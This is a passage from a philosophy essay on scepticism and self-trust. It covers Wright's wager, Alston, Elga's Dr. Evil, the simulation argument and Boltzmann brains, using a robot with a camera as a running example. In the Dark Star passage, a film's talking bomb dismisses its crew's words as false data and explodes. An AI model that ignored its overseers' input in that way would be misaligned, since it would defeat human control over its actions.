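Wright explains the idea with a version of Robinson Crusoe, who is starving on an island where the only food is strange, brightly coloured fruit. He has no evidence that it is safe. But if the fruit is safe, he will survive only by eating it, and if it isn't, he will die whether or not he eats it. Eating it is a *dominant* strategy, meaning it does better than the alternatives in some circumstances and no worse in any.

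The same reasoning seems to apply to experience. If our senses are reliable, using them is the best way to learn about our surroundings. If they aren't, nothing else we have will do any better. Suppose an agent has 100 opportunities to form a belief, and that valid experience would lead it to the truth 95 times. Counting true beliefs gives this table:

| | Experience is valid | Experience is invalid |
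|---|---|---|
| Trust experience | 95 | 0 |
| Suspend judgement | 0 | 0 |

Trust is the dominant option, so the agent should trust its experience whatever credence it gives to being deceived, short of certainty. The wager is attractive because the agent would not have to settle where its first credence should come from.

But the table counts only true beliefs, as do Wright's own tables for induction. An agent that suspends judgement avoids errors, which can be harmful. Errors may be harmless if the deception is total, since a brain in a vat won't bump into anything, but not all deception is total.

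Suppose that the robot really is rolling around a room, and that its camera is good at detecting furniture but can't detect glass. Of its 100 beliefs about what is in its way, 60 are true and 40 are false. A true belief is worth one point and a false one costs three, because the robot breaks things. Adding this possibility to the table gives:

| | Valid: 95 true, 5 false | Partly deceived: 60 true, 40 false | Wholly deceived: errors cost nothing |
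|---|---|---|---|
| Trust experience | 95 − 15 = 80 | 60 − 120 = −60 | 0 |
| Suspend judgement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A partly deceived robot would do better to suspend judgement, so trust is no longer dominant. If an error loses *c* times as many points as a true belief earns, trust scores higher than suspending judgement only when more than c/(1 + c) of the beliefs are true, a threshold of 75% here. The robot would score highest, at 60, by believing its camera about furniture and suspending judgement about glass, but it would have to know which beliefs to doubt.

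The robot can still choose the option with the higher expected score. With these numbers, it should trust its camera if it thinks valid experience is more than three-quarters as probable as partial deception. This condition is weak, but it requires a credence about how reliable the camera is, and the wager was supposed to work without one. Pedersen (2009) argues in *Entitlement, value and rationality* that Wright's view can't rest on either dominance or expected value, and looks for another basis.

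Wright himself found two further limits. The wager assumes from the start that there are material objects to learn about. Even if it shows that our senses are *generally* a good guide, someone could still worry that they have been a brain in a vat since yesterday.

Another objection is that people can't choose to trust something the way Crusoe chooses to eat. Wright replies that we already trust our senses, and that the wager is meant to show whether that trust is rational, not to persuade us to start.

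The wager does work if suspending judgement is bad enough. If suspending judgement lost the robot 100 points in every column, trust would be dominant again, as eating is for Crusoe. If there is a real world, a person who suspended judgement about everything they saw would soon starve.

### No other practice to switch to

Alston thought that suspending judgement altogether wasn't an option. In 1993, he argued that perception has no non-circular defence, then offered a practical defence instead. We can't look into any question without some way of forming beliefs. Replacing the ways we have would be very difficult, if possible at all, and any replacement would also lack a non-circular defence. So he concluded that it is reasonable to keep using "the practices we find to be firmly rooted in our lives" and to take them to be reliable.

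In *The Argument for Practical Rationality*, Plantinga describes this as settling for second best, and Alston himself said he was defending the rationality of using these practices, not proving that they are reliable. But the sceptic never denied that it is practical to use our eyes. To say more, Alston needed to connect practical rationality with reliability. In *Perceiving God*, he argued that if it is practically rational to engage in a practice, then it is epistemically rational to suppose that it is reliable. *Practical and epistemic justification in Alston's "Perceiving God"* (2008) rejects his argument for this step. Crusoe's case suggests why the step is doubtful, since he has an excellent reason to eat the fruit but no reason to think it nutritious.

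By 2005 Alston had given up the practical argument, calling it "defective" and "cumbersome", according to a review of his book *Beyond "Justification"* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He now said only that anyone who investigates their ways of forming beliefs has to use whatever they accept as reliable at the time. He also appealed to Reid's argument against trusting reason while questioning perception.

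The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how Alston's later position differs from scepticism. A sceptic can agree that we have no choice but to rely on our sources of belief and still say that we aren't justified in doing so. The later position is easier to defend than the earlier one because it claims less. Alston no longer offers the agent a reason to trust its sources. He only observes that it will have to use some of them even to ask whether it should trust them.

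### Rival entitlements

In *Perceiving God*, Alston extended his defence of established practices beyond perception to forming beliefs about God from religious experience. But different religions have different established practices, which lead people to incompatible beliefs, and each community could say that its own practice is firmly rooted and that no rival practice can be supported without circularity.

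Wright's theory has a similar problem. Wittgenstein imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist, and asked whether we could call this wrong without just judging them by our own standards. Wright has an answer if the oracle predicts the weather, because those people could check its predictions against the actual weather. The case is harder if a community claims a special sense for spirits who leave no visible trace. They have no evidence that the sense is unreliable, and they could check it only by using it again, so their trust seems to meet both of Wright's conditions.

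Wright discusses a similar case, a supposed faculty for detecting other possible worlds that have no connection with ours. He says we might be entitled to trust the faculty but not any particular theory about what it detects. That would stop the community from claiming an entitlement to believe in spirits. By Wright's own account, though, this kind of entitlement doesn't extend to the existence of a material world either, so the reply leaves us no better off than the community. He asks what would prevent someone from claiming an entitlement to wood spirits, ectoplasm and gods. In 2014 he still regarded separating entitlements from prejudices as perhaps the most serious problem for his theory.

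His requirement that the inquiry be worth pursuing may help. The people who sense spirits also use their eyes and memories, so they could stop inquiring into spirits and still investigate everything else, but they could investigate very little without perception and memory. This gives perception a stronger claim to be taken for granted than the sense for spirits has. But a source can be indispensable and still unreliable, as a faulty camera is for a robot with no other sensor.

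## What follows for oneself from showing that another agent is deceived

On Wright's view, we are entitled to trust our senses until we have sufficient reason to think they are unreliable, and learning something about another person might give us such a reason. Suppose I open a panel behind your head and find a cable running to a computer that has been producing everything you see. I tell you that there is no garden outside your window and that your experience comes from a machine. You answer that mine could too.

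In a 1961 story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, Professor Corcoran keeps artificial minds in boxes and supplies them with recorded sights and sounds, so that each takes itself for a person in an ordinary world. Corcoran suspects that he is himself in a box in someone else's laboratory. Jerzy Jarzębski, whose summary appears in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1986), describes a made reality of this kind as absolutely separate from its maker's world. If Corcoran is in a box, then, he can't find this out by looking around his laboratory, and can only suspect that somebody has done to him what he has done to others.

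In John Carpenter's film *Dark Star* (1974), a talking bomb has failed to detach from a spaceship and is about to explode. Lieutenant Doolittle persuades it to doubt its sensory data by giving it what Seven Days (2015) calls a crash course in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. The bomb has a moment of what Screen Slate's *Dark Star* calls "Cartesian doubt" and puts off exploding because it can't be sure that the order to explode was real. But when the crew next speak to it, it dismisses them as false data, decides that it is the only thing that exists, and explodes. Doolittle's argument had reached the bomb through its inputs, just as the order had, so a bomb that distrusts all its inputs has no more reason to listen to him than to obey the order.

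### Three commitments

"Yours could be too" may be asking me to accept any of these claims:

- It is possible that a machine produces my experience.
- This is more probable than I thought before I found your cable.
- I must distrust my way of forming beliefs as much as I distrust yours.

I could easily have granted that such deception is possible before I met you. Your cable also shows that somebody really has the equipment, so the deception is more than conceivable. But granting that it is possible commits me only to a credence above 0, which can be very small.

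Whether finding that you are deceived makes it more probable that I am too depends on how I found out. Suppose the robot works in a large factory where some robots have real cameras and others receive images from a simulator. It has a credence of 0.99 that one robot in a thousand is connected to the simulator, and 0.01 that half of them are. It knows nothing about its own wiring, so its credence that it is connected is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006. It then picks another robot at random, opens it up and finds a cable to the simulator. This finding is 500 times as probable if half the robots are connected as it is if one in a thousand is, so the robot's credence that half are connected rises to about 0.83. Its credence that it is connected itself rises to about 0.42.

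Now suppose that a guide who knows the wiring of every robot had offered to show it a connected one. The guide could have done this on either hypothesis, so the robot's credence that it is connected would have stayed at 0.006. It would also have stayed the same if the robot had already known what proportion are connected. Your deception therefore makes mine more probable only if it tells me something new about how common such deception is among agents like me. (If I am deceived, the factory I inspected may be part of the deception, a problem for any theory that undercuts its own evidence.)

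The demand that I distrust my own method is much stronger, and the cable doesn't support it. I distrust what you see because a computer produces it regardless of what is outside your window. To apply that argument to myself, I would need evidence that a computer produces what I see, and I have none. But if my only objection were that you can't check your senses without using them, it would apply to me too, so it could justify distrusting you only if it also justified distrusting myself.

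Other reasons carry over to only some agents. If the robot finds that another robot misses glass doors because of a software bug, and both run the same software, the first robot should stop trusting its own camera about glass.

You might make the same argument about me, since your computer could show you opening a panel behind my head and finding a cable. Your case against me would then seem to you as good as mine against you. So finding your cable doesn't prove that I am the undeceived one. Still, your reply by itself gives me no reason to think there is a cable behind my head.

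### The argument from exposed error

I found your cable by looking. In the 1950s two Oxford philosophers, Gilbert Ryle and J. L. Austin, argued that facts like this defeat general doubt about the senses. In *Dilemmas* (1954), Ryle compared mistaken perceptions to counterfeit coins. A forger in a country without coinage would have nothing to copy, so there can be false coins only where there are, or have been, genuine ones. Similarly, Ryle thought, some perceptions can be mistaken only if others are accurate. Austin's *Sense and Sensibilia*, a set of lectures published in 1962 after his death, adds that we recognise deception by comparing it with ordinary cases in which nothing has gone wrong.

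Applied to my discovery, the argument goes like this:

1. I have shown that you are deceived.
2. I could show this only by accurately perceiving the cable.
3. So at least one perception is accurate, and it is mine.

If someone accepts my discovery that another agent is deceived and concludes from it that nobody ever perceives anything accurately, a good reply is that their evidence depends on my eyes working.

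But you needn't accept step 1. You can say that *if* my eyes are working, I have found a cable, and that neither of us knows whether they are. The comparison with coins doesn't help me find out. Even if there must be genuine coins somewhere, every coin in my purse may be counterfeit. And if someone had melted down all the mint's own coins last year, every coin now in circulation could be counterfeit.

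The minds in Corcoran's boxes meet Austin's condition too. One of them may take a shadow for a cat, look again and correct itself. It knows what a mistake is and how to find one, because it can compare one part of the recording with another. If the condition is that somebody must perceive something accurately, Corcoran's view of his laboratory would satisfy it. So even if error always presupposes some accurate perception, that doesn't show that I am the one who perceives accurately.

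### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

When I found your cable, I had evidence that you lacked. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the American philosopher Adam Elga described a case in which neither agent has evidence that the other lacks. Dr. Evil is in a base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone. The Force says it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and he is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

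Dr. Evil knows that there are two people in this state and that one of them is wrong about who he is, but he doesn't know which one he is. A belief about which one he is would be *self-locating*, because it concerns his place in the world rather than what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) repeats an example from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. Perry believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but only later realised that he himself was the shopper.

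Dr. Evil's memory of growing up as Dr. Evil doesn't show that he isn't Dup, since Dup seems to remember the same thing. Elga compares him to O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the boot of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. When O'Leary wakes at one, his lack of any memory of waking earlier doesn't show that it is one o'clock, since he would lack that memory at two as well.

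Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should have credence 1/2 that he is Dup. He relies on an *indifference principle*, under which an agent should give equal credence to being each individual, within one possible world, whose state is subjectively indistinguishable from its own. With n duplicates, Dr. Evil's credence that he is one of them should be n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for nine duplicates and 0.99 for ninety-nine.

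The restriction to one possible world matters because Elga thinks it would be absurd to give a credence of 1/2 to being a brain in a vat merely because such a brain could have experiences like mine. Whether there is such a brain is a question about what the world contains, and he thinks we may reasonably give very little credence to sceptical answers. But once I am confident that the brain exists and that its experience matches mine, I can no longer use that low credence to dismiss the possibility that I am the brain. So showing that another agent is deceived gives me reason to doubt my own experience only if, for all I can tell, I might be that agent.

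Elga is uneasy that, on this reasoning, the fate of the Earth could depend on who had made the most brains in vats. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of them, all matching his own state, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then have to think that he was probably one of them. The Force could respond by making thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil by making millions.

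### Whether the credences must be equal

Elga tries to derive the 1/2 from other claims. A man called Al goes to sleep. Researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, they let only Al wake up, and if tails, only the duplicate. Elga argues that whoever wakes should still have a credence of 0.1 in heads, because Al knew beforehand that somebody would wake up feeling exactly like him, so waking up gives no evidence about the coin.

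To see what follows, let p be the credence Al should have that he is Al in the ordinary case where both of them wake. Since the coin has no influence on who he is in that case, Bayes' rule gives his credence in heads once he learns that only one of them is awake:

> P(heads | awake) = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

This equals 0.1 only if p is 1/2.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the derivation is circular. If Al instead starts from a p of 0.9, the formula gives him a credence of 0.5 in heads when he wakes, because he is probably Al, and if he is Al, the coin landed heads. He is consistent in holding this credence. The premise that his credence stays at 0.1 is correct only if p was already 1/2, which is what Elga set out to prove. When they put this to Elga by email, he answered that the argument isn't circular if one accepts the premise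 because it is appealing in itself, without deriving it from indifference.

I think the premise has some appeal of its own. If p is 0.9, Al can work out before he falls asleep that whoever wakes up will have a credence of 0.5 in heads, however the coin lands. That looks like the kind of no-lose investigation Titelbaum found in Roxanne's bootstrapping. But the comparison isn't exact, because the rule against such investigations assumes that the agent only gains information. Azhar and colleagues point out that Al has also lost some, since he knew who he was when he went to bed.

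They still think equal credences are a reasonable default for someone with no reason to favour either answer, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

Brian Weatherson's objection, published in 2005, goes further. As Azhar and colleagues summarise it, he distinguishes risk, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where we can't assign a precise one. A coin toss is a risk, but who Al is when he wakes is an uncertainty, and because the toss determines who wakes, the coin becomes uncertain too. A range of credences may then be more appropriate than a single number. If p ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, the formula gives Al a credence in heads between about 0.01 and 0.5. Dr. Evil would have a range too, and whether he should surrender might depend on which part of it he acts on, but he still couldn't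 remain certain that he is Dr. Evil.

### When the duplicate may not exist

Agents seldom know that they have a duplicate. Suppose the message says only that the Force used a random device with a 0.1 chance of making a duplicate, and that Dup, if he exists, is reading the same message. The indifference principle alone doesn't settle this case, because it compares people within one possible world, and this case involves two.

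One rule keeps the credence that there is a duplicate at 0.1 and divides it equally between the two people who would then exist. Another rule multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of people in it who are in Dr. Evil's state, which gives 0.9 × 1 for the world without a duplicate and 0.1 × 2 for the world with one. It then divides each result by their total, 1.1, so that the credences sum to 1.

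| Possibility | Keep the 0.1 and divide it | Weight each world by its number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicate, and I am Dr. Evil | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| There is a duplicate, and I am Dr. Evil | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| There is a duplicate, and I am the duplicate | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Philosophers associate the first column of credences with the *self-sampling assumption* and the second with the *self-indication assumption*. The gap between 0.05 and 0.09 widens as the number of duplicates grows. If the random device had a 0.1 chance of producing a million of them, the credence in being a duplicate would be just under 0.1 on the rule that keeps the 0.1, and about 0.99999 on the rule that counts people. On the first rule, the number of duplicates matters only once we suppose that they exist. On the second, my being in this state is evidence for whichever world contains more people in that state, so even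 an unlikely story can become nearly certain if it contains enough duplicates.

Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't settle the choice. It never lowers a credence of 1, so it can't explain why Dr. Evil, who was certain of his identity before the message, should stop being certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers broadly agree that the standard rules need amending for self-locating beliefs, but they have proposed several rival amendments.

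### What breaks the symmetry

Elga repeats a story that the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program supplying their experience is labeled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that there are nine such brains, with experiences indistinguishable from his, then by the indifference principle, his credence that he is one of them should be 0.9.

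If the label were "Farmer milks cows", these brains would give him no reason to doubt his own experience, because he isn't milking cows and so isn't one of them. He may still worry that another laboratory runs a program about dusting, but these brains are no evidence of that. Likewise, my discovery of your cable gives me no reason to doubt my own experience unless your computer also produces the experience of finding a cable behind somebody's head.

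A difference in experience helps an agent work out whether it is the deceived one only if it knows how that difference is related to the deception. Suppose Dr. Evil and Dup each roll a die, and the numbers differ. Dr. Evil sees a four, but he can't work out from this who he is, because he doesn't know which of them rolled it. If he knows that the Force forgot to copy a scratch on Dr. Evil's desk, he can find out by looking for the scratch.

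Knowing what causes the deception also helps, because it shows which agents are at risk. A doctor who treats a patient with Charles Bonnet syndrome knows that his visions come from eye disease. If her own eyes are healthy, his visions give her no reason to doubt what she sees. But she had to rely on an examination to learn that her eyes are healthy, just as I have to rely on my eyes to check a mirror for a cable behind my head. Seeing no cable is evidence against a careless simulator, but not against a perfect deceiver, which would leave the cable out of the reflection.

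### The simulation argument

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an argument that puts everyone in something like Dr. Evil's position. It starts from the prospect that civilisations like ours will one day be able to run computer simulations containing conscious people. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that survive long enough to do this, g the fraction of those that choose to, and N the average number of simulated histories like ours that each of these runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, the fraction of people with lives like ours who are simulated is:

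> fgN / (fgN + 1)

If only 1% of civilisations survive and 1% of those run simulations, but each runs a million, then fgN is 100 and the fraction is about 0.99. When N is very large, the fraction is low only if f or g is tiny. Chalmers summarises Bostrom's conclusion as saying that either we are probably simulated, or most unsimulated civilisations won't choose to create simulated people, or most of them will die out before they can.

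Bostrom needs a broader principle than Elga's to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to my credence that I am simulated, because simulated people needn't have experiences that exactly match mine. He compares the case to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and I know nothing else that bears on whether I do, my credence that I carry it should be 0.6. It is reasonable to apply the same reasoning to simulation as long as I have no evidence that simulated people would lack. If Chalmers is right about what simulated people's beliefs refer to, being simulated needn't mean being deceived about tables and chairs.

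Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, asks why anyone would create simulated people in large numbers. He sees no reason to simulate a whole world for research when a small part for a short time might do, and he thinks doing it for recreation would be rather sadistic. He also dismisses the motive in the film *The Matrix*, where machines use people as a source of electricity, because the machines would have to feed them. He thinks our ignorance of motives is too serious a problem to handle by lowering the probability a little, because the argument is supposed to show that our own picture of the world predicts many simulated people. It loses much of its force whenever it has to appeal to unknown motives.

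Chalmers replies that simulators would have the same reasons people have for running simulations today, such as science, engineering and prediction. If simulating whole universes took few resources, scientists could learn a lot by running many of them with different laws. He adds that Bostrom's conclusion already allows for doubts about motive, since one of its three possibilities is that most civilisations won't choose to create simulated people. His reply answers the charge that simulators would have no motive at all, but it doesn't show that N is large, because scientists who want to study different laws of nature might run a great many universes that contain nobody like us.

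Godfrey-Smith also doubts that a computer could have experience like ours. He suspects that experience depends on physical details of the brain, including slow electrical oscillations and the exact timing of nerve signals, which a program might represent without reproducing. If he is right, my experience is evidence that simulated people would lack, which breaks the symmetry between them and me. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so human-like behaviour can't depend on perfect timing, and that a running program contains real patterns of cause and effect. He concedes that the biological view is still a serious possibility.

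He then roughly estimates that even a doubter should give at least 10% credence to conscious human-like simulations being possible, and at least 10% to civilisations creating many of them. If the two are independent, that gives at least a 1% credence that most human-like beings are simulated, which he thinks is enough to take the idea seriously.

Given this 1%, how likely I am to be simulated depends on the rule I use for updating. Suppose that if civilisations create simulated people, there are 99 of them for each unsimulated person, and that otherwise there are none. Suppose also that the number of unsimulated people is the same either way. If I keep my credence in each possible world fixed, my credence that I am simulated is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%. If I weight each world by its number of people, it is 0.99/(0.99 + 1), or about 50%. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the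 disagreement about motive.

### Self-trust and trust in others

We usually learn from other agents. In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), the American philosopher Richard Foley argued that trusting ourselves puts pressure on us to trust other people. Nobody can prove without circularity that their own faculties are reliable, so everyone has to trust themselves to some extent. But my faculties and circumstances are broadly similar to other people's, and I got many of my opinions from them, so it would be inconsistent to trust myself without proof while presuming that they are unreliable.

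Linda Zagzebski made a related argument in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). When I reflect on why I trust myself, I find that I have certain natural faculties and try to use them carefully to reach the truth. Other people have the same faculties and often take the same care, so I am committed to trusting them too. Foley thinks my presumption in favour of your opinion normally lapses if I already hold a conflicting one. Zagzebski denies that the conflict automatically counts against you, because my trust in you has the same basis as my trust in myself.

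Even if self-trust requires trust in others, I can distrust you after discovering your cable and consistently go on trusting myself. Foley and Zagzebski both base the requirement on similarity. I presumed that you were reliable because I took your senses to be connected to the world as mine seem to be, and the cable shows that yours aren't. But if I keep finding cables in people who had seemed no different from me, I do have reason to doubt myself, as did the robot whose random inspection raised its credence in its own deception to 0.42.

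Conversely, trusting others requires trusting oneself, though not necessarily on the same subject. A colour-blind man can reasonably ask a friend whether his tie is green and believe the answer over his own eyes. But he has to trust his ears to know what the friend said, and his memory to use the answer later. Someone who distrusted all their own faculties couldn't rely on the friend instead, since they would have no reason to think the friend had spoken.

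## When experience supplies evidence that it is unreliable

The robot that opened another robot at random and found a cable to the simulator became much more doubtful about its own camera. But it saw the cable through that camera. If it is connected to the simulator itself, it may never have opened anything, and then it has lost its reason for doubt. Some theories in science and philosophy put people in the same position:

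1. My observations support a theory.
2. If the theory is true, my observations are unreliable.
3. So if the theory is true, I have no good reason to believe it.

Bertrand Russell gave a short example in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940). Naive realism is the view that things are just as we experience them, so that grass has the greenness we see and snow has the coldness we feel. People who took this for granted studied the world and arrived at physics, which describes grass and snow as particles without that greenness or coldness. Russell concluded that "naive realism, if true, is false; therefore it is false."

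Physics survives this problem because it needs only part of naive realism to be true. A physicist reading a dial has to be right about where the needle points, but it doesn't matter whether the needle is black in the way it looks. Other theories leave much less of experience to rely on.

### Observers that form by chance

In the late nineteenth century, the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained why things tend towards disorder. If you shake salt and pepper together in a jar, they mix, because the grains can be mixed in far more ways than they can be separated. *Entropy* measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same from the outside, and by the *second law of thermodynamics*, the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. On Boltzmann's account, this is overwhelmingly probable rather than certain. If you shook the jar for long enough, the salt and pepper would briefly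 separate.

Boltzmann wondered whether everything we can see is the aftermath of a chance event like that in an otherwise dead universe. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out a problem with this idea, which Carroll (2017) explains in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*. The probability of a chance fall in entropy shrinks exponentially with its size, so small fluctuations vastly outnumber large ones. If all we know is that there are observers, we should expect the smallest fluctuation that produces one. That would be something like a lone brain that forms in empty space, has a few thoughts and falls apart. Physicists call it a *Boltzmann brain*.

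These brains became a practical worry for cosmologists after 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If that energy never changes, the universe will expand forever and the galaxies will thin out to nothing, but space will keep a tiny temperature, and anything with a temperature may fluctuate. Carroll estimates how many brains this would produce, assuming that a brain needs at least about a gram of matter:

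| | A universe that lasts 10^18 seconds, roughly its present age | A universe that lasts e^(10^122) seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observers | 10^11 to 10^124 | 10^11 to 10^124 |
| Boltzmann brains | practically none | about e^(10^122) |

Estimates of the number of ordinary observers vary enormously because nobody knows how much life there is. This uncertainty makes no difference, because almost any assumptions about Boltzmann brains give a ratio between the two that is close to 0 or close to infinity, depending on whether the universe lasts long enough.

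Our universe may not produce Boltzmann brains. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space settles into a quantum state in which nothing happens, so no such brains form. Carroll concedes that this is controversial.

### Memories of nothing

A photograph of a birthday party is normally good evidence of the party, but a photograph can also form by chance. A fluctuation that produces only the photograph is far more probable than one that produces the party as well, and the same is true of memories. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* uses Shakespeare as an example. Entropy was lower in the sixteenth century than it is now, so if our world is a fluctuation, it is much more likely to have produced today's libraries, with his plays already in them, than the century he lived in.

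Fluctuations can produce rooms with people in them as well as lone brains, so having arms and legs and sitting in a room doesn't show that you are not a fluctuation. Carroll imagines a scientist who tries to settle the matter with a radio telescope. She detects the radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a second, and detects it again. If the radiation had been part of a fluctuation, it should have vanished. But in a universe of this kind, nearly everyone who remembers waiting and looking again is a fluctuation that has just formed with that memory.

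### Carroll's argument

Physicists often object to these cosmologies that if one of them were true, I would almost certainly be a Boltzmann brain, and I'm not one. Carroll thinks we aren't entitled to the second claim. His own argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose I accept, because of what astronomers have observed, a cosmology in which nearly all observers with my exact experience are fluctuations.
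2. Then I am probably a fluctuation.
3. If I am a fluctuation, my memories of physics and astronomy formed by chance.
4. So I have no reason to accept the cosmology.

Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable*, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher David Albert, and says they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed." He accepts that one of them may be true, but thinks we should give them all a prior credence of about 0, because it is unreasonable to take seriously a theory that implies we have no right to take any theory seriously.

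Step 2 relies on the indifference principle, which also put Dr. Evil in doubt about who he was. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025), in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, argue that even if all my evidence supports the existence of huge numbers of duplicate brains, it doesn't support my being one. In an earlier paper, Dogramaci appealed to the rule that we should reason from everything we know. On this rule, if most observers are Boltzmann brains, but I know something about myself that is true of few Boltzmann brains, I should go by the narrower group of observers it is true of. This is right if I do know it, but if all I have is an experience that the brains share, there is no narrower group to go by.

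### A pill that scrambles labels

In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) grants the indifference principle for the sake of argument and denies that there is any instability. He describes someone who swallows a pill from what they think is an aspirin bottle, then reads on the label that the bottle contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If they trust the label, they should conclude that they have taken the drug and so shouldn't trust the label. If they don't trust it, they seem to have no reason to think they have taken the drug.

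Assigning probabilities resolves the puzzle. Suppose that before reading the label, I have a credence of 0.98 that nothing is wrong, 0.01 that the pill is Labelscramble, and 0.01 that somebody put a random label on a bottle of aspirin. A hallucinated label and a random label are each equally likely to show any of 1,000 drug descriptions. I would never see this label if nothing were wrong, so my credence in that possibility drops to 0. The label had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing under each of the other two possibilities, so my credence in each rises to 0.50.

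What I see is therefore strong evidence that my eyes may not be working. I can use this evidence without trusting the label, because I knew beforehand how probable this experience was under each possibility. But if Labelscramble instead made people see random strings of a hundred characters, a readable label would be almost conclusive evidence that I *hadn't* taken it.

Elga thinks the Boltzmann case works the same way. Given the indifference principle, I should doubt that I am an ordinary human in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. I should then divide most of my credence between being an ordinary human in a universe too small to have such brains and being a Boltzmann brain in a large one. How I divide it depends on how probable each possibility makes my experience.

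### Page's calculation

Page (2017) had already worked this out in a simple model in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*. He agrees with Carroll that the theories are cognitively unstable, but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them without a special principle. A brain that forms by chance can have any experience, and most possible experiences are a jumble.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible orderly experiences and a billion jumbled ones. If only ordinary observers exist, every experience is orderly, and the probability of mine is 1 in 1,000. If Boltzmann brains make up nearly all observers and their experiences are spread evenly over all the possibilities, it is about 1 in a billion. My experience therefore favours the theory without Boltzmann brains by about a million to one:

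> P(my experience | no Boltzmann brains) / P(my experience | mostly Boltzmann brains) ≈ 1 + (jumbled experiences / orderly experiences)

Someone would need to start out a million times more confident in the theory with Boltzmann brains to end up considering the two theories equally probable.

This calculation has an advantage over the evidence of telescopes because it needs only the fact that my experience is orderly now, which I can accept while doubting all my memories. But it also needs a rule for inferring what I should expect to experience from what a universe contains. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, argue that physical theories don't always determine what agents should expect to observe, and they treat Boltzmann brains as an example. Page uses the *proportion* of observers who have my experience. If I use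 the *number* of them instead, as the self-indication assumption recommends, the calculation favors a universe full of Boltzmann brains, because so many of them will share my experience by chance.

### The evidence for the laws of physics

The case for being a Boltzmann brain starts from the laws of physics. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, ask how we know those laws. A law connects the state of the world at one time with its state at another, so nobody can learn it from the present alone. We learned these laws from records of past experiments.

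If the records are reliable, we know the laws, but we also know that the past was much as we remember it, so we aren't fluctuations. If the records aren't reliable, we don't know the laws and have no reason to think we are fluctuations. The standard argument infers the laws from the records and then rejects the records. Rovelli and Wolpert grant that "all evidence can be doubted" but object that "doubting selectively leads to shaky conclusions." They compare the argument to a murder trial in which the jury sees a video that places Bob at the scene, but not a second video in which a robber takes Bob's gun from his coat and fires it.

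I think this is a good objection to the standard argument. It doesn't establish that the records are reliable, which is merely an assumption of one of the two cases. Rovelli and Wolpert defend that assumption by saying it leads to a coherent and predictive picture of the world. But coherence supports a belief only if we already have some trust in the sources that agree, and the predictions seem successful only if we remember making them.

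*Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) identifies a circularity that does not depend on the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. Footprints on a beach are evidence that someone walked there only if the sand was smooth beforehand. The second law leads us to expect an orderly past of that kind. Without it, the footprints might as well have formed by the random motion of the sand. Every kind of memory we understand seems to depend on the second law in this way, and we assume that the brain does too. But our evidence for the second law consists of records and memories, so Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the only known way to establish the law is ultimately to assume it.

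They also show why Boltzmann's mathematics can't remove the circularity. The laws he used work equally well in both directions of time, so what they imply about the past depends on which moments we take as given. Suppose, as a toy example, that a system is orderly for one minute in a hundred on average, and that the minutes just before and just after an orderly minute are each orderly half the time. If I know only that the system is orderly now, I should be 99% confident that it was disorderly an hour ago. But if I also know that it was orderly two minutes ago, I should be about 99% confident that it was orderly in the minute between.

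Someone who takes only the present state of the universe as given will conclude that it is a fluctuation, while starting from only a low-entropy Big Bang leads to the conclusion that entropy has been rising ever since. Wolpert and colleagues say that people who reason in either way leave out evidence they trust, and that we can't use physics to decide which evidence to trust in the first place.

They add a hypothesis that Carroll's argument can't rule out, in which the universe reached its lowest entropy by chance in the year 1000. The second law has held since then, so our records of every physics experiment are accurate, and we can consistently rely on them. But the ruins of Rome formed by chance, and there were never any Romans. So a theory can be radically sceptical without undermining the evidence for the laws that make it possible.

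### Plantinga on evolution

Plantinga, who agreed with Alston that perception has no non-circular defence, argued in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) that some people's beliefs about their own origins undermine themselves. His target is anyone who accepts both evolution and *naturalism*, by which he means the view that there is no God or anything like God. The argument goes roughly like this:

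1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human faculties are reliable is low, or nobody can say what it is.
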